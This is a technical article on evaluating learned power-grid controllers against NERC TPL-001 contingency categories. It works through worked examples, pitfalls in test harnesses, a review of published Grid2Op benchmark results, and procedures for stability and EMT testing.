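For P3 and P6, the single-loss conditions apply until the second loss. At that moment, the tester saves the grid state, including the plant's output, any unfinished orders and the minutes each line has spent above its normal rating. The run then returns to step 2 with the second element.

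In the town, a controller that stops at 60 MW passes P1 but fails P6, because the next line loss puts all 240 MW of imports on the last line, 160 percent of its emergency rating. P6 permits load shedding, but the line has no rating that allows 240 MW even briefly, so the controller has no time to shed load.

A better controller continues raising the plant's output to 150 MW. Imports fall to 150 MW, or 75 MW on each of the two remaining lines. After the second loss, the last line carries 150 MW, exactly its emergency rating. The plant is already at maximum output, so the controller must shed 30 MW of load within half an hour to reduce the line's flow to 120 MW. P6 permits this, so the controller passes.

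If the second line fails before any adjustment, the last line has to carry 270 MW, which is 180 percent of its emergency rating. This is an extreme event with no required performance. The last line would probably trip, leaving the plant with ten times the load it was serving and blacking out the town. The blackout would not count as cascading under the criteria of ITC Holdings, which looks for three or more further elements tripping, or at least one tripping with a loss of 1,000 MW of load or 2,000 MW of generation. The tester should record the 300 MW of lost load separately, since a yes-or-no check for cascading would miss it.

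No controller could pass the P3 test on this grid. If the plant fails first, the town imports all 300 MW, and each line carries 100 MW. Losing a line then puts 150 MW on each of the other two. They must come down to 120 MW each, but the town has no other plant, so the only remedy is to shed 60 MW of load, which P3 forbids. On a real grid, the tester can check whether a pass is possible by running an optimal power flow, which searches the permitted adjustments for a combination that meets every limit. If none exists, the grid needs a Corrective Action Plan, or the load shedding has to go through the approval process for footnote 12.

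The software must also replace the lost generation from the right place. After a plant trips in the eastern United States, generators across the whole interconnected grid make up the lost power. About 95 percent of the rotating mass is west of New England, so ISO New England models the missing power as coming from a generator in the Tennessee Valley. If the software held imports constant and raised the output of a plant inside the region, it would understate the flow on the lines that bring power in.

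Some utilities apply a stricter test when the first outage is planned. ITC Holdings studies the loss of another element while a line or generator is out for maintenance, and does not allow planners to shed load beyond what footnote 12 permits. It applies this test at up to 85 percent of peak load in Michigan and 70 percent in its Midwest system. If the town's 300 MW is its peak, its load at 85 percent would be 255 MW. With one line out and the plant at 150 MW, losing a second line leaves 105 MW on the last one, which passes without shedding load. At full load, the last line would carry 150 MW and the grid would fail the test. The highest load that passes is 270 MW, the plant's maximum output plus the last line's normal rating.

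### The time between losses

If the plant can raise its output by only 3 MW a minute, the 30 MW increase for P1 takes 10 minutes, well within the half hour.

The 120 MW for P6 takes 40 minutes, so a plant that starts at minute 5 reaches 150 MW at minute 45. Between those times its output is

G(t) = 30 + 3(t − 5)

and a second loss at time t puts 300 − G(t) on the last line. In the table, the controller orders the full 120 MW at its first observation.

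| Second loss, minutes after the first | Plant output | Flow on the last line | Share of emergency rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 MW | 270 MW | 180% | Extreme event, no required performance |
| 15 | 60 MW | 240 MW | 160% | Fails if scored as P6 |
| 30 | 105 MW | 195 MW | 130% | Fails P6 |
| 45 or more | 150 MW | 150 MW | 100% | Passes P6 after shedding 30 MW |

The controller makes the same decision in every row. NERC doesn't specify the time between the losses in Table 1, so the same controller passes if the tester allows an hour but fails with half an hour.

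Regional rules are more specific. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC, 2023) counts adjustments that operators can make within 30 minutes, and for generation it uses ten-minute operating reserve, the extra output that plants can deliver in ten minutes. ISO New England also counts only increases available within ten minutes of notification, and it counts at most 1,200 MW of resources turned on. It allows 30 minutes for other steps, such as cutting a generator's output or reducing imports. In the town, generation can rise by 30 MW in ten minutes at 3 MW a minute, so under either rule the last line would carry 240 MW and the grid would fail P6.

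CAISO, in a proposed amendment to its reliability requirements, also gives operators 30 minutes to prepare for the next contingency. In that time they must assess the grid, choose a redispatch, give the instructions and wait for the plants to respond, so CAISO assumes that fast-responding plants must be available within 20 minutes. The town's plant could add 60 MW in those 20 minutes, leaving the last line to carry 210 MW, or 140 percent of its emergency rating.

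The learned controller saves five of the ten minutes available to people. The plant's ramp rate limits the gain from those five minutes to 15 MW, far less than the shortfall.

The alternative is to run the plant higher before anything fails, which CAISO also accepts for slower resources. With τ minutes between the losses and a delay of δ minutes before the plant starts to move, the plant's output before the first loss must be at least

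150 − 3(τ − δ)

For a 30-minute interval, the plant runs at 75 MW with the controller's five-minute delay and at 90 MW with a ten-minute delay for operators. It therefore runs at two and a half to three times its cheapest output at every peak, in case two lines fail.

Preventive dispatch can also keep a controller from acting after the first outage. With the plant at 75 MW, losing one line leaves 112.5 MW on each of the others, which is within the normal rating. A controller that waits for an overload would do nothing at that point, and losing a second line would then put 225 MW on the last one. The tester should therefore start these runs from the dispatch that the utility would use.

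### Power flows that do not converge

The solver starts from a guess and improves it until the power into and out of every bus balances. Sometimes it finds no solution because the grid has no workable voltage, which is how voltage collapse usually appears in a steady-state study. But the starting guess may also have been poor, or two automatic devices in the model may keep reversing each other's moves. A test script that skips unsolved cases leaves some of the worst events out of the results and raises the pass rate.

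If the town's case with 240 MW on the last line does not solve, the tester can start from 150 MW, which does, and raise the imports in 10 MW steps, using each solution as the next starting guess. If the solver reaches 240 MW, the original starting guess caused the failure, and the case is an ordinary overload. If it stops at 200 MW even with smaller steps and other starting guesses, the voltage has probably collapsed there. ITC Holdings plans for at least a 5 percent margin from the point of voltage instability, which would limit the line to about 190 MW whatever its thermal rating.

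Control rooms have a routine for unsolved cases. Operators must assess the real grid every 30 minutes, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and that assessment includes contingency analysis. ISO New England's *Contingency Analysis* (2024), a control-room procedure, gives them 30 minutes from the last successful assessment to resolve an unsolved contingency. They study it separately, compare results with local control centers and neighboring operators, and log the reason it did not solve, calling technical support if they cannot find the reason within 15 minutes. A tester has more time and can rerun the case in a second program, but should count the case as a failure until someone records why it did not solve.

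### Switching that splits the grid

A controller can clear an overload by cutting off the customers whose load causes it. Suppose a topology agent responds to the first line loss in the town by opening breakers so that the plant and 60 MW of load form an island. The two lines then carry the remaining 240 MW of load, 120 MW each. No line exceeds its normal rating, so the agent passes a test that checks only rho.

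In reality the island has 30 MW of generation for 60 MW of load, and its customers would probably lose power. Some programs leave out an island that has no designated balancing generator, while others assign one and let it supply 30 MW that the island doesn't have. Comparing load served with the load saved in step 1 catches the first error, because L is 60 MW. To catch the second, the tester has to trace which buses remain connected after every switching action and check that each island's generation can cover its load.

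Some separation is legitimate. After a first loss, ITC Holdings lets planners rearrange the grid so that the second loss directly disconnects a defined pocket of customers. In the town, operators could raise the plant's output to 60 MW and split the substation in two. One half would serve 120 MW of load from one line. The other would serve 180 MW from the plant and the remaining line, which would also carry 120 MW. If the first half's line failed, its 120 MW of customers would lose power, but the other line would stay within its rating.

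A learned agent could find this arrangement on its own, and it would score well because load lost directly with a line is usually Consequential Load Loss. But it disconnects four times as much load as raising the plant to 150 MW and shedding 30 MW. If the other line failed instead, up to 180 MW would be lost. ITC Holdings limits such losses for its Michigan companies by counting directly lost load toward a 300 MW cap in P6. Testers should report total load lost, D − S, alongside L.

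### Actions that oscillate

A controller may fix an overload and then undo the fix. Suppose the developer trained the town's controller with a penalty for redispatch costs. At minute 5 it orders 30 MW more from the plant, and the flows on the lines fall to 120 MW at minute 15. At minute 20 it detects no overload and returns the plant to 30 MW. The flows are back at 135 MW by minute 30, so it orders another increase, which takes full effect at minute 40. At minute 45 it lowers the plant's output again.

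A test that stops at minute 15 gives a false pass. A longer test can too if it restarts the 30-minute clock whenever a line drops to its normal rating, because no single overload lasts more than 20 minutes. In the first 65 minutes, however, the lines are above their normal rating for 55 minutes, with only two five-minute breaks to cool. The count M therefore has to continue through such short breaks.

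The tester can detect the pattern by saving the topology and dispatch after every action and flagging any state the controller returns to after leaving it. Cycling can do harm even when no line overloads. An agent that splits and rejoins a substation every ten minutes wears out breakers, and operators may be working from a contingency analysis of a topology that no longer exists. If the controller has not settled within a set period, such as an hour, while load and generation are constant, the run should count as a failure.

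### Limits from the wrong rating

Planning programs store several ratings for each line, and utilities use the fields differently. ISO New England puts the normal rating in the first field, a long-time emergency rating in the second and a 15-minute rating in the third. Erichsen and colleagues suggest using the third field for the loading at which relays trip the line. Code that reads the third field as an emergency rating would be right for ISO New England's model, but in a model that follows Erichsen and colleagues' suggestion it would let lines run up to the point of tripping.

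Mixing up normal and emergency ratings can hide a controller's failure to act. If the tester enters 150 MW as the town lines' continuous limit, a flow of 135 MW gives a rho of 0.90. A controller with a threshold of 0.95 does nothing, the simulator shows no overload, and the run passes. On the real grid, the lines would exceed their 30-minute rating.

The rating must also be one that planners are allowed to use. ISO New England generally plans to the long-time emergency rating, which applies for 12 hours in summer and 4 hours in winter. It accepts the 15-minute rating mainly in areas that export power and can relieve the lines by lowering generation. The town imports power, so planners there probably could not use a short rating like the town's 150 MW. Operators in New England also have a limit for emergencies that they can relieve within five minutes, but planners are not allowed to use it.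 A simulator with that limit could pass a fast controller on an event that the planning study counts as a failure.

Emergency ratings depend on how hot the equipment was beforehand. PacifiCorp allows its large transmission transformers to carry 150 percent of their nameplate rating for 30 minutes in summer, assuming they carried 70 percent before. If a similar assumption applied to transformers at the ends of the town's lines, the 150 MW rating would apply only if the lines had carried at most 84 MW (70 percent of 120 MW). They carry 90 MW in the normal state, so the rating would be slightly too high even for the first loss. It would hold for the second loss if the controller had raised the plant to 150 MW and brought the lines down to 75 MW, but not if the controller had stopped the plant at 120 MW.

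Ratings also depend on the season. For one common type of transformer, PacifiCorp's generic one-hour limit is 152 percent of nameplate in winter and 130 percent in summer. A tester should store each rating with its duration, season and assumed prior loading, and have the program reject a run when the simulated conditions do not match.

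## What published outage tests of learned controllers have found

Published outage tests of learned controllers follow little of the procedure above. Nearly all use the Grid2Op simulator, in which a program occasionally disconnects a random line, and measure how long the grid keeps running. These tests cover part of P1. No published study seems to have run a learned controller through a P3 or P6 sequence and scored the grid after each loss, although outages overlap by chance in some tests.

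### The competition opponent

In 2020 RTE added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines, to one track of its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes its design. The grid is about a third of a standard 118-bus test grid and has 59 lines, ten of which the opponent can attack. Once in each 24-hour period, at a random time, it disconnects one of the ten for four hours, and the agent cannot reconnect the line until then. The opponent is more likely to attack lines carrying more than their usual load.

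In the competition, an agent scores 0 for doing nothing, 80 for completing every scenario, and up to 100 if it also keeps costs low. Omnes and colleagues ran four leading agents with and without the opponent. The agent that did best under attack scored 71 without the opponent and 61 with it. An agent from an earlier competition, which had no opponent, fell from 58 to 19. Training against outages therefore seems to help, but only one agent in the comparison came from the earlier competition.

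Each attack disconnects a single line, so the closest category is P1. The other 49 lines are never attacked, and no generator or shunt device fails. The designers picked lines that also go out for maintenance so that agents would already have seen those outages in training, but a planner also has to cover unfamiliar ones.

### Simulating every single line loss

The 2019 voltage controller from the first section was tested on even fewer outages, since only four lines could fail. Later agents have been tested on larger grids and more outages. But they mostly change topology in a simulator that controls voltage automatically, so their tests provide almost no evidence on voltage limits.

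Omnes and colleagues also went beyond random attacks. At every five-minute step of 24 week-long scenarios, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked for overloads. They combined the ten results into one score:

R = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₁₀S₁₀, with w_j = e^(−λ(j−1)/9)

S is 1 if losing a line causes no overload and 0 if it does, and the results are ordered from worst to best. λ is set so that the worst 20 percent of the losses, two of the ten lines, carry 95 percent of the weight. The weights are then about 1, 0.22, 0.05 and so on. A grid that withstands nine of the ten losses gets only about 22 percent of the maximum score, compared with 90 percent under a plain average. The weighted score is much closer to Table 1, under which one failed P1 event is a failure.

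The competition winner had the highest score in almost all the scenarios. Two other agents that had done well in the competition scored little better than a program that only reconnects lines. Omnes and colleagues think these two agents rely on correcting overloads after a loss, which the score cannot capture because it is based on the grid's state before the agent can respond. An agent with a low score could therefore still pass P1, since planners may count adjustments made within the emergency rating. In several high-load scenarios, no agent kept the grid secure for long.

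Newer agents have superseded the ones in this study, but its method of simulating every listed loss at every step is still closer to a planning study than most later tests, which went back to measuring survival.

### Choosing actions that withstand the next loss

In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) used N-1 to choose topology actions. Their search program combined each possible action with the loss of each line in a chosen subset. It recorded the highest loading on any line across these cases and favored the actions with the lowest maximum. The search produced 300 actions, which they added to the 208 that an earlier agent used.

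The tests used the 24 scenarios of the 2020 competition, with the opponent, and every run was repeated with 30 random seeds. A rule-based agent scored 38.4 on average with the old actions and 41.9 with the new ones. It reached 48.9 when it also returned substations to their original arrangement in quiet periods. A reinforcement learning agent with both improvements scored 49.1, which was not significantly different (p = 0.85). Learning reduced computing time, but the new actions and the return rule produced nearly all of the gain in score.

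Scores also varied from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of about four points, so a small difference between two agents in a single run means little. The learned agent completed only four of the 24 scenarios in every one of its 30 runs. The learned agent that had taken second place in the 2020 competition did poorly on every seed when Lehna and colleagues ran it on a newer version of Grid2Op. A tester should therefore repeat the tests after a simulator update, even if the controller has not changed.

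In 2025, Hassouna and colleagues extended this approach to the full 118-substation grid. Their agent uses a graph neural network, which passes information along the grid's connections. It learned by imitating a program that simulates every action and takes the best one. The agent learned a score for each action rather than only the program's choice, so it could rank several good actions.

One version adds an N-1 filter. The network ranks 2,030 actions, and the filter simulates the top ten, each with no outage and with single line outages, for up to 1,850 outage cases per decision. It picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If all ten leave an overload after some outage, the filter ignores outages and picks the action with the lowest loading on the current grid.

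Over 52 week-long scenarios and 20 seeds, this version scored 44.4, against 43.8 without the filter. Median survival was 1,299 of 2,016 steps with the filter and 1,293 without it. The standard deviation across seeds was above three points, so the difference in scores could be due to chance. Hassouna and colleagues tested whether this version differed significantly from four other agents, but not from the unfiltered version. They also do not report how often the grid met N-1 after the agent had acted, so readers cannot calculate a P1 pass rate from their results.

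A software problem affects any outage test in Grid2Op. When an agent rearranged a substation, its command by default also assigned a bus to any disconnected line there, and the simulator rejected the whole command. After a line loss, the agent therefore could not rearrange the substations at either end of the line, where doing so might help most. Correcting this raised the score of an older reinforcement learning agent from 37.1 to 39.4. Results from before the correction may understate what agents can do after an outage. Testers should log rejected commands separately from decisions to do nothing.

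### Hard cases left out

The N-1 filter omits only line 93. Earlier research had found that losing this line inevitably starts a cascade within three time steps, or 15 minutes. Omitting it makes sense for choosing actions because the filter rates each action by its worst outage. If losing line 93 overloads the grid whatever the agent does, all ten actions would fail every time, and the agent would always ignore outages.

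In an acceptance test, losing line 93 is an ordinary P1 event, and P1 does not allow cascading. A planner who found this result would record a grid failure and write a Corrective Action Plan. Testers should keep the line on the list and report that the grid fails with and without the controller. Otherwise, a reader who sees that the controller passed every case may conclude that the grid meets N-1.

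The cascade may also be avoidable in other ways. The agents in this research mainly change topology, while operators can also redispatch generators. Grid2Op also trips overloaded lines sooner than a half-hour emergency rating requires. An optimal power flow over the permitted adjustments could show whether any of them prevents the cascade.

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) tests a decision transformer, a neural network that generates control actions as a sequence, on a 140-bus model of the grid in the northeastern United States and eastern Canada. The power-flow solver found no solution for 19 of the 20 line losses. The paper attributes this to the solver and to the grid model's narrow voltage margins, and it assesses the controller only on the cases that converged. But it also describes the 19 cases as heading toward voltage collapse, which would be a P1 failure. The controller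 therefore has a P1 result for only one line loss, and the other 19 will remain unknown until someone works up to each case in steps from one that can be solved.

The same study simulated 20 generator losses, and all of them converged. This is the closest published evidence on the generator part of P1. The learned controller held the frequency at 60 Hz each time, but so did a conventional feedback controller, so the test provides no evidence that learning helped.

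### Random disconnections in newer benchmarks

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a five-bus grid to keep line loading low, stay close to the original topology, and switch rarely. They compared these agents with one trained only on line loading, while an attacker disconnected random lines. The table shows how much of a week the grid survived on average.

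| Line disconnections | Three objectives | Line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| At most two a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| At most four a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

The agents with three objectives did better in every row. But they survived longer with two outages a day than with none, and the other agent survived longer with four than with two. More outages should not help a grid, so these reversals are probably noise. The study used several random seeds but only two test scenarios. For each seed, the researchers trained a set of policies with different weights on the three objectives and kept the one that survived longest, which favors the three-objective agents.

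*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a standard benchmark developed with several grid operators. On its 14-substation grid, which has scheduled maintenance but no opponent, a common reinforcement learning algorithm kept the grid running for 99 percent of an episode once it had a rule to do nothing below 95 percent loading. With an opponent, the best agents survived 29 percent of an episode on a 36-substation grid and 28 percent on a 118-substation grid. The best result on a 118-substation grid without an opponent was only 19 percent, so the opponent does not explain the drop, and survival reflects outages together with everything else that makes a grid hard to run.

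*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up benchmark in which several agents each control one area of the grid. It tested agents on two years of data. On the 14-substation grid, again with no opponent, topology agents survived 79 percent of an episode, compared with 18 percent for the do-nothing baseline. On the 118-substation grid, which has an opponent, a single redispatch agent survived 67 percent and a group of agents 58 percent, compared with 29 percent for doing nothing. The topology agents failed to control that grid.

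Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks, RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR, includes an explicit N-1 test. RL2Grid recommends simulating failures exhaustively, or designing an attacker for the particular controller, instead of relying on random opponents. MARL2Grid-TR calls for measures beyond average survival, including robustness to rare but critical contingencies.

In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted the search method of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, and reached 98.4 percent survival on the 14-bus grid. The standard version of this grid has no opponent, so the result is closer to P0 than to P1.

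### What survival time hides

Grid2Op ends an episode when a load or generator is disconnected, which is stricter than Table 1. An episode also ends if part of the grid becomes an island or the power flow has no solution. Otherwise, surviving an episode is a much looser test than meeting Table 1. A line may exceed its limit for two steps, return below it, and exceed it again without ending the episode. Even if the line trips, the episode continues unless the trip causes one of the failures above. Low voltage does not end an episode unless the power flow has no solution.

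Averages can also hide a specific P1 failure. Suppose an opponent attacks one of ten lines each day, choosing both the line and the time uniformly at random. Losing one particular line blacks out the grid only during the six busiest hours of the day, so each attack has a 1 in 40 chance of causing a blackout. The grid then survives the full week in about 84 percent of runs (0.975⁷), and average survival is about 92 percent of the week. A planning study at peak load would simulate the loss of that line and find the failure every time.

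Training an agent for survival does little to teach it to keep the grid secure against losses that rarely or never happen in training. Zetto and colleagues tried several ways of shortening the list of allowed actions, including one based on an N-1 criterion that left 82 actions. Agents with the full list of 203 distinct actions learned faster and more steadily. They suggest that a short list can leave out actions an agent needs in extreme congestion. On a grid without unexpected outages, the survival figure would not show any loss of N-1 security that came with the longer list.

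Low survival does not prove a P1 failure either, because the benchmark grids are already weak. In the scenarios of Hassouna and colleagues, the median run with no action ended after 229 steps, or 19 hours. A grid that meets TPL-001 without a controller would not collapse within a day under ordinary conditions. These benchmarks measure how well an agent keeps a weak grid running, but a utility also needs to know whether the agent would harm a grid that is already reliable.

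### A safety shield after a line loss

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests recovery from a line loss more directly. The controller has a learned policy that proposes actions and a safety shield that simulates each proposal one step ahead. If the proposal would push any line past its limit, the shield blocks it and the controller does nothing. Malik forced line outages on the 14-bus grid in 20 episodes, each 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) long.

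| Controller | Average steps survived | Average highest rho | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The full controller kept every line within its limit on average, which is closer to the P1 criterion than survival alone. The shield can block a harmful action, but it cannot relieve an overload caused by the outage itself. Doing nothing is unsafe in that case, which is why the average peak in the middle row was well above 1 even though the shield was working.

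The evidence is still weak. Malik gives no do-nothing baseline for the outage test, and 200 steps is short. Zetto and colleagues found that doing nothing on the 14-bus grid lasted 847 steps on average, although without forced outages. Malik places the outage at the start of the episode in one passage and during it in another, and does not say which lines failed. The grid has 20 lines, so 20 episodes could have covered every line loss once. Malik's preprint also contains placeholder text about figures, so it appears to be an unfinished draft.

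### Outages that overlap

The closest test to P6 comes from a 2026 competition on a 118-bus grid. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an opponent that can attack 22 lines in three regions. Each region has its own random schedule, with attacks lasting two hours and gaps lasting 30 hours on average. If the schedules are independent and every attack goes ahead, each region has a line out about 6 percent of the time, and two or more regions have outages at once about 1 percent of the time, or roughly two hours a week.

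Some of these overlaps would resemble P6, because the agent has time to adjust after the first loss. If the second loss came before the agent could act, it would count as an extreme event. The competition score does not separate these two cases from each other, or overlapping outages from single ones.

The controller in the study completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios, partly by avoiding attacks. Under the competition's rules, an attack does not start if any of the region's attackable lines is already out, so the controller tries to keep one line open in each of the three regions. In 764 local runs, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed runs from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain the rule and warn that an attacker who could hit other lines might exploit the lost redundancy. Real faults can occur when a line is already out, and a grid with three lines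 open has less margin for the next loss.

The rule also distorts comparisons between controllers. A program that only reconnects lines completed 92 of the 764 runs, fewer than the 152 completed by a do-nothing baseline, because each reconnection exposed the region to another attack. The program faced 3,513 attacks and the baseline 1,226. With a fixed contingency list, every controller would face the same events.

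This controller is also not learned. It simulates candidate actions over the next ten minutes and picks the best. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learned parts to propose actions, rank them, or choose them directly. None gave a detectable benefit, and the version that chose actions directly got worse with training. They also trained classifiers to predict which actions would let the grid survive a later contingency. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, the classifiers ranked the first higher 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They limit their conclusion about learned parts to the models they tried.

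Random attacks can also overlap with scheduled maintenance in the RL2Grid versions that include both. This resembles the P1 studies that planners run with a known outage in the base case, but the published survival rates combine those hours with all others.

### Evidence by category

The table lists the closest steady-state tests for each category. None of these studies simulates P2, P4, P5 or P7 events.

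| Category | Closest published test | Result | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Zetto and colleagues, 14-bus grid | 98.4% average survival | No check of voltage limits; short overloads allowed |
| P1, line loss, before the controller responds | Omnes and colleagues, ten lines at every step | No agent stayed secure in several high-load scenarios | 49 other lines; voltage |
| P1, line loss, after the controller responds | Malik, 14-bus grid | Full survival, average highest rho 0.85 | No do-nothing baseline; no list of failed lines |
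| P1, line loss, large grid | Hassouna and colleagues, 118-substation grid with N-1 filter | Median survival of 1,299 out of 2,016 steps | Line 93 left out of the filter; no pass rate for each loss |
| P1, generator loss | *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, 20 generators | 60 Hz held in all 20 cases | A conventional controller did as well; 19 of 20 line losses in the same study had no solution |
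| P1, shunt device or DC pole | None | None | Everything |
| P3 | None | None | Everything |
| P6 | Krame Kadurha and colleagues, overlaps by chance | 189 of 208 scenarios completed | Controller not learned; it avoided most attacks; no separate score for overlaps |

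## Running the fault and stability tests

A steady-state test starts from a grid that has already settled after a fault, so it cannot show whether the grid would settle. In the seconds after a short circuit, generators can fall out of step, voltage can stay low, and inverter-based plants can disconnect. A stability simulation models the grid through these seconds in steps of a few milliseconds.

### What a fault does to a generator

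A generator's rotor angle is how far its rotor runs ahead of a reference point on the grid. Up to 90 degrees, a larger angle sends more power through the lines. Beyond 90 degrees, it sends less. During a nearby fault, the turbine's excess power makes the angle grow:

d²δ/dt² = (180 f / H) × (P_m − P_e)

Here δ is the angle in degrees and f is 60 Hz. P_m is the turbine's power and P_e is the electrical output, both as fractions of the plant's rating. H is the number of seconds that the energy stored in the rotating machine could supply its rated output.

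Suppose a plant with H = 4 seconds is running at full output with a rotor angle of 30 degrees when a three-phase fault at its terminals cuts P_e to zero. The angle then grows by 1,350t² degrees in t seconds, reaching 44 degrees after 0.1 seconds and 114 degrees after 0.25 seconds.

Suppose the breakers clear the fault by disconnecting one line, and the remaining lines can carry at most 1.5 times the plant's output. The rotor keeps swinging outward and returns only if it stops before 138 degrees. Past that point the lines carry less power than the turbine supplies. The largest safe angle at clearing, δ_c, is the one at which the energy gained during the fault equals the energy the lines can still remove. With angles in radians:

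cos δ_c = (δ_max − δ_0)/1.5 + cos δ_max = 1.888/1.5 − 0.745 = 0.513

This gives 59 degrees. The rotor reaches that angle after 0.147 seconds, which is the critical clearing time. Normal clearing at 0.1 seconds keeps the plant in synchronism. Delayed clearing by backup equipment might take 0.25 seconds, which would cause the plant to lose synchronism.

The single line-to-ground faults in P4 and P5 still let the plant deliver some power, so its rotor speeds up more slowly. But delayed clearing usually disconnects more lines, so the remaining lines can carry less power.

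A small change in a plant's output can make it unstable. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) reports a stability limit of 665 MW for one simulated plant, based on a comparison of runs at 665 and 670 MW. Testers should therefore vary a plant's output in small steps near its limit.

A controller also has little time to respond in this example. If the breakers clear the fault at 0.25 seconds, the rotor passes 138 degrees about 0.04 seconds later. A controller that needs 0.1 seconds to measure, decide and act would start when the rotor is near 180 degrees. If they clear it at 0.16 seconds, the rotor takes about a quarter of a second to reach 138 degrees, which leaves the same controller about 0.15 seconds to brake it.

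### Damping, voltage recovery and one planner's limits

Generators that stay in step still swing against each other. Damping is how quickly these swings die down, and engineers express it as a damping ratio. At a ratio of 3 percent, each swing is about 17 percent smaller than the one before.

Voltage can also recover slowly. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes events at several US utilities in which voltage stayed low for seconds after the fault ended. The main cause is air-conditioner motors, which stall when the voltage dips and then draw a heavy current that keeps it low.

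ITC Holdings sets these limits for its Michigan and Midwest systems:

| Check | Limit in P1 to P7 |
|---|---|
| Synchronism | No synchronous generator may swing about 180 degrees from the reference generator without returning |
| Damping | At least 3 percent for every oscillation between 0.1 and 2 Hz |
| Voltage dip | After the first swing, no bus below 70 percent of nominal for more than half a second |
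| Voltage recovery | Within 8 seconds of clearing, at least 92 percent of nominal in Michigan and 93 percent in the Midwest |

Customers may have stricter voltage requirements. ITC Holdings' rule on synchronism is stricter than NERC's for P2 to P7, since it lets a generator lose synchronism only as a case-by-case exception.

### Procedure

1. Connect the controller and run the simulation for a second or more without a fault. If the generators drift or the controller acts, find the cause before continuing.
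2. Apply the fault type that Table 1 lists for the category. ITC Holdings uses a harsher two-phase fault for P4 in Michigan, so run both types there.
3. Clear the fault, after about 0.1 seconds in normal clearing. In P4, a breaker-failure relay often opens the neighboring breakers 0.2 to 0.25 seconds after the fault begins. In P5, remote relays may take from 0.3 seconds to more than a second. Use the utility's actual relay settings.
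4. Give the controller measurements that are as old as they would be in service, and delay its commands by the time the equipment needs. For example, 0.02 seconds to measure, 0.05 to communicate, 0.01 to compute and 0.08 to open a breaker add up to 0.16 seconds.
5. Let the simulated protection trip any generator, inverter-based plant or line that reaches its trip settings.
6. Continue for at least 30 seconds. A 0.4 Hz oscillation with 3 percent damping takes that long to shrink to a tenth of its size.
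7. Check synchronism, damping, voltage recovery, further trips and the amount of load shed.
8. Repeat with the controller off, and then with its delay increased in steps until the grid fails.

The last step shows how much extra delay the controller can tolerate. If it passes at 0.16 seconds and fails at 0.18, a slow communication link could cause a failure.

### When to simulate the waveforms

Ordinary stability programs treat voltages and currents as smooth 60 Hz waves whose size and timing change gradually. This works well for rotor swings, which take half a second or more. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation instead calculates the actual waveform on each of the three phases, in steps of perhaps 50 microseconds.

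Testers need electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation when the result depends on events within a single AC cycle. An inverter tracks the grid's voltage to time the current it injects, and after a fault it can lose track and disconnect. The risk is greatest on a weak part of the grid, where the inverter's own current strongly affects the voltage it is tracking. Nearby inverters can also disturb each other, and converters on DC lines can misfire. A stability program leaves out the fast controls, so it may show all this equipment riding through the fault.

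The short-circuit ratio is a common measure of grid strength. It is the power the grid could feed into a fault at the plant's connection, divided by the plant's rating. Engineers often consider the grid weak at that point if the ratio is below about 3. If the grid could supply 1,200 MVA at a 300 MW solar plant, the ratio is 4. If a topology agent then splits the substation and halves the supply, the ratio falls to 2, and the tester needs an EMT run for a case that ordinary simulation could handle before the agent acted. A controller that directly commands inverters within a cycle also needs EMT tests, wherever it is on the grid.

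TPL-001-5.1 does not specify the type of simulation. A 30-second run takes 600,000 steps in an electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation and 7,500 four-millisecond steps in a stability program, so testers usually model only the area around the inverters in EMT. They can screen cases with the stability program, then use EMT to rerun those with weak connections, inverter trips or very small margins.

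### Experiments with learned emergency controllers

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained two controllers in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* and released their training platform, which later research could use for comparison. One controller, on a four-generator grid, switched a 400 MW resistor that brakes generators by absorbing power. It kept the grid stable in all 220 test scenarios, which had faults lasting 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. The grid could withstand faults of up to 0.583 seconds without the brake, so it would have survived normally cleared faults without any controller.

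Huang and colleagues' second controller shed load to speed up voltage recovery on a 39-bus grid. It observed voltages and remaining load every 0.1 seconds and could disconnect 20 percent of the load at each of three buses. They tested 960 combinations of load level, motor behavior, fault location and fault duration, of which 462 led to delayed voltage recovery without any control action. The controller earned a higher reward than conventional undervoltage relays in 92 percent of those 462 cases.

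The learned controller was also compared with an optimization program that predicts the grid's response from a model. The controller did better in 57 percent of cases when the program's model was accurate, and in 91 percent when the model's motor settings were off by 10 percent. Its computation took 0.13 seconds on average, compared with 24 seconds for the program. These results compare rewards, so they do not give a pass rate against a voltage criterion. The faults also ended by themselves, with no line or generator disconnected, so none of the scenarios was a complete P1 event.

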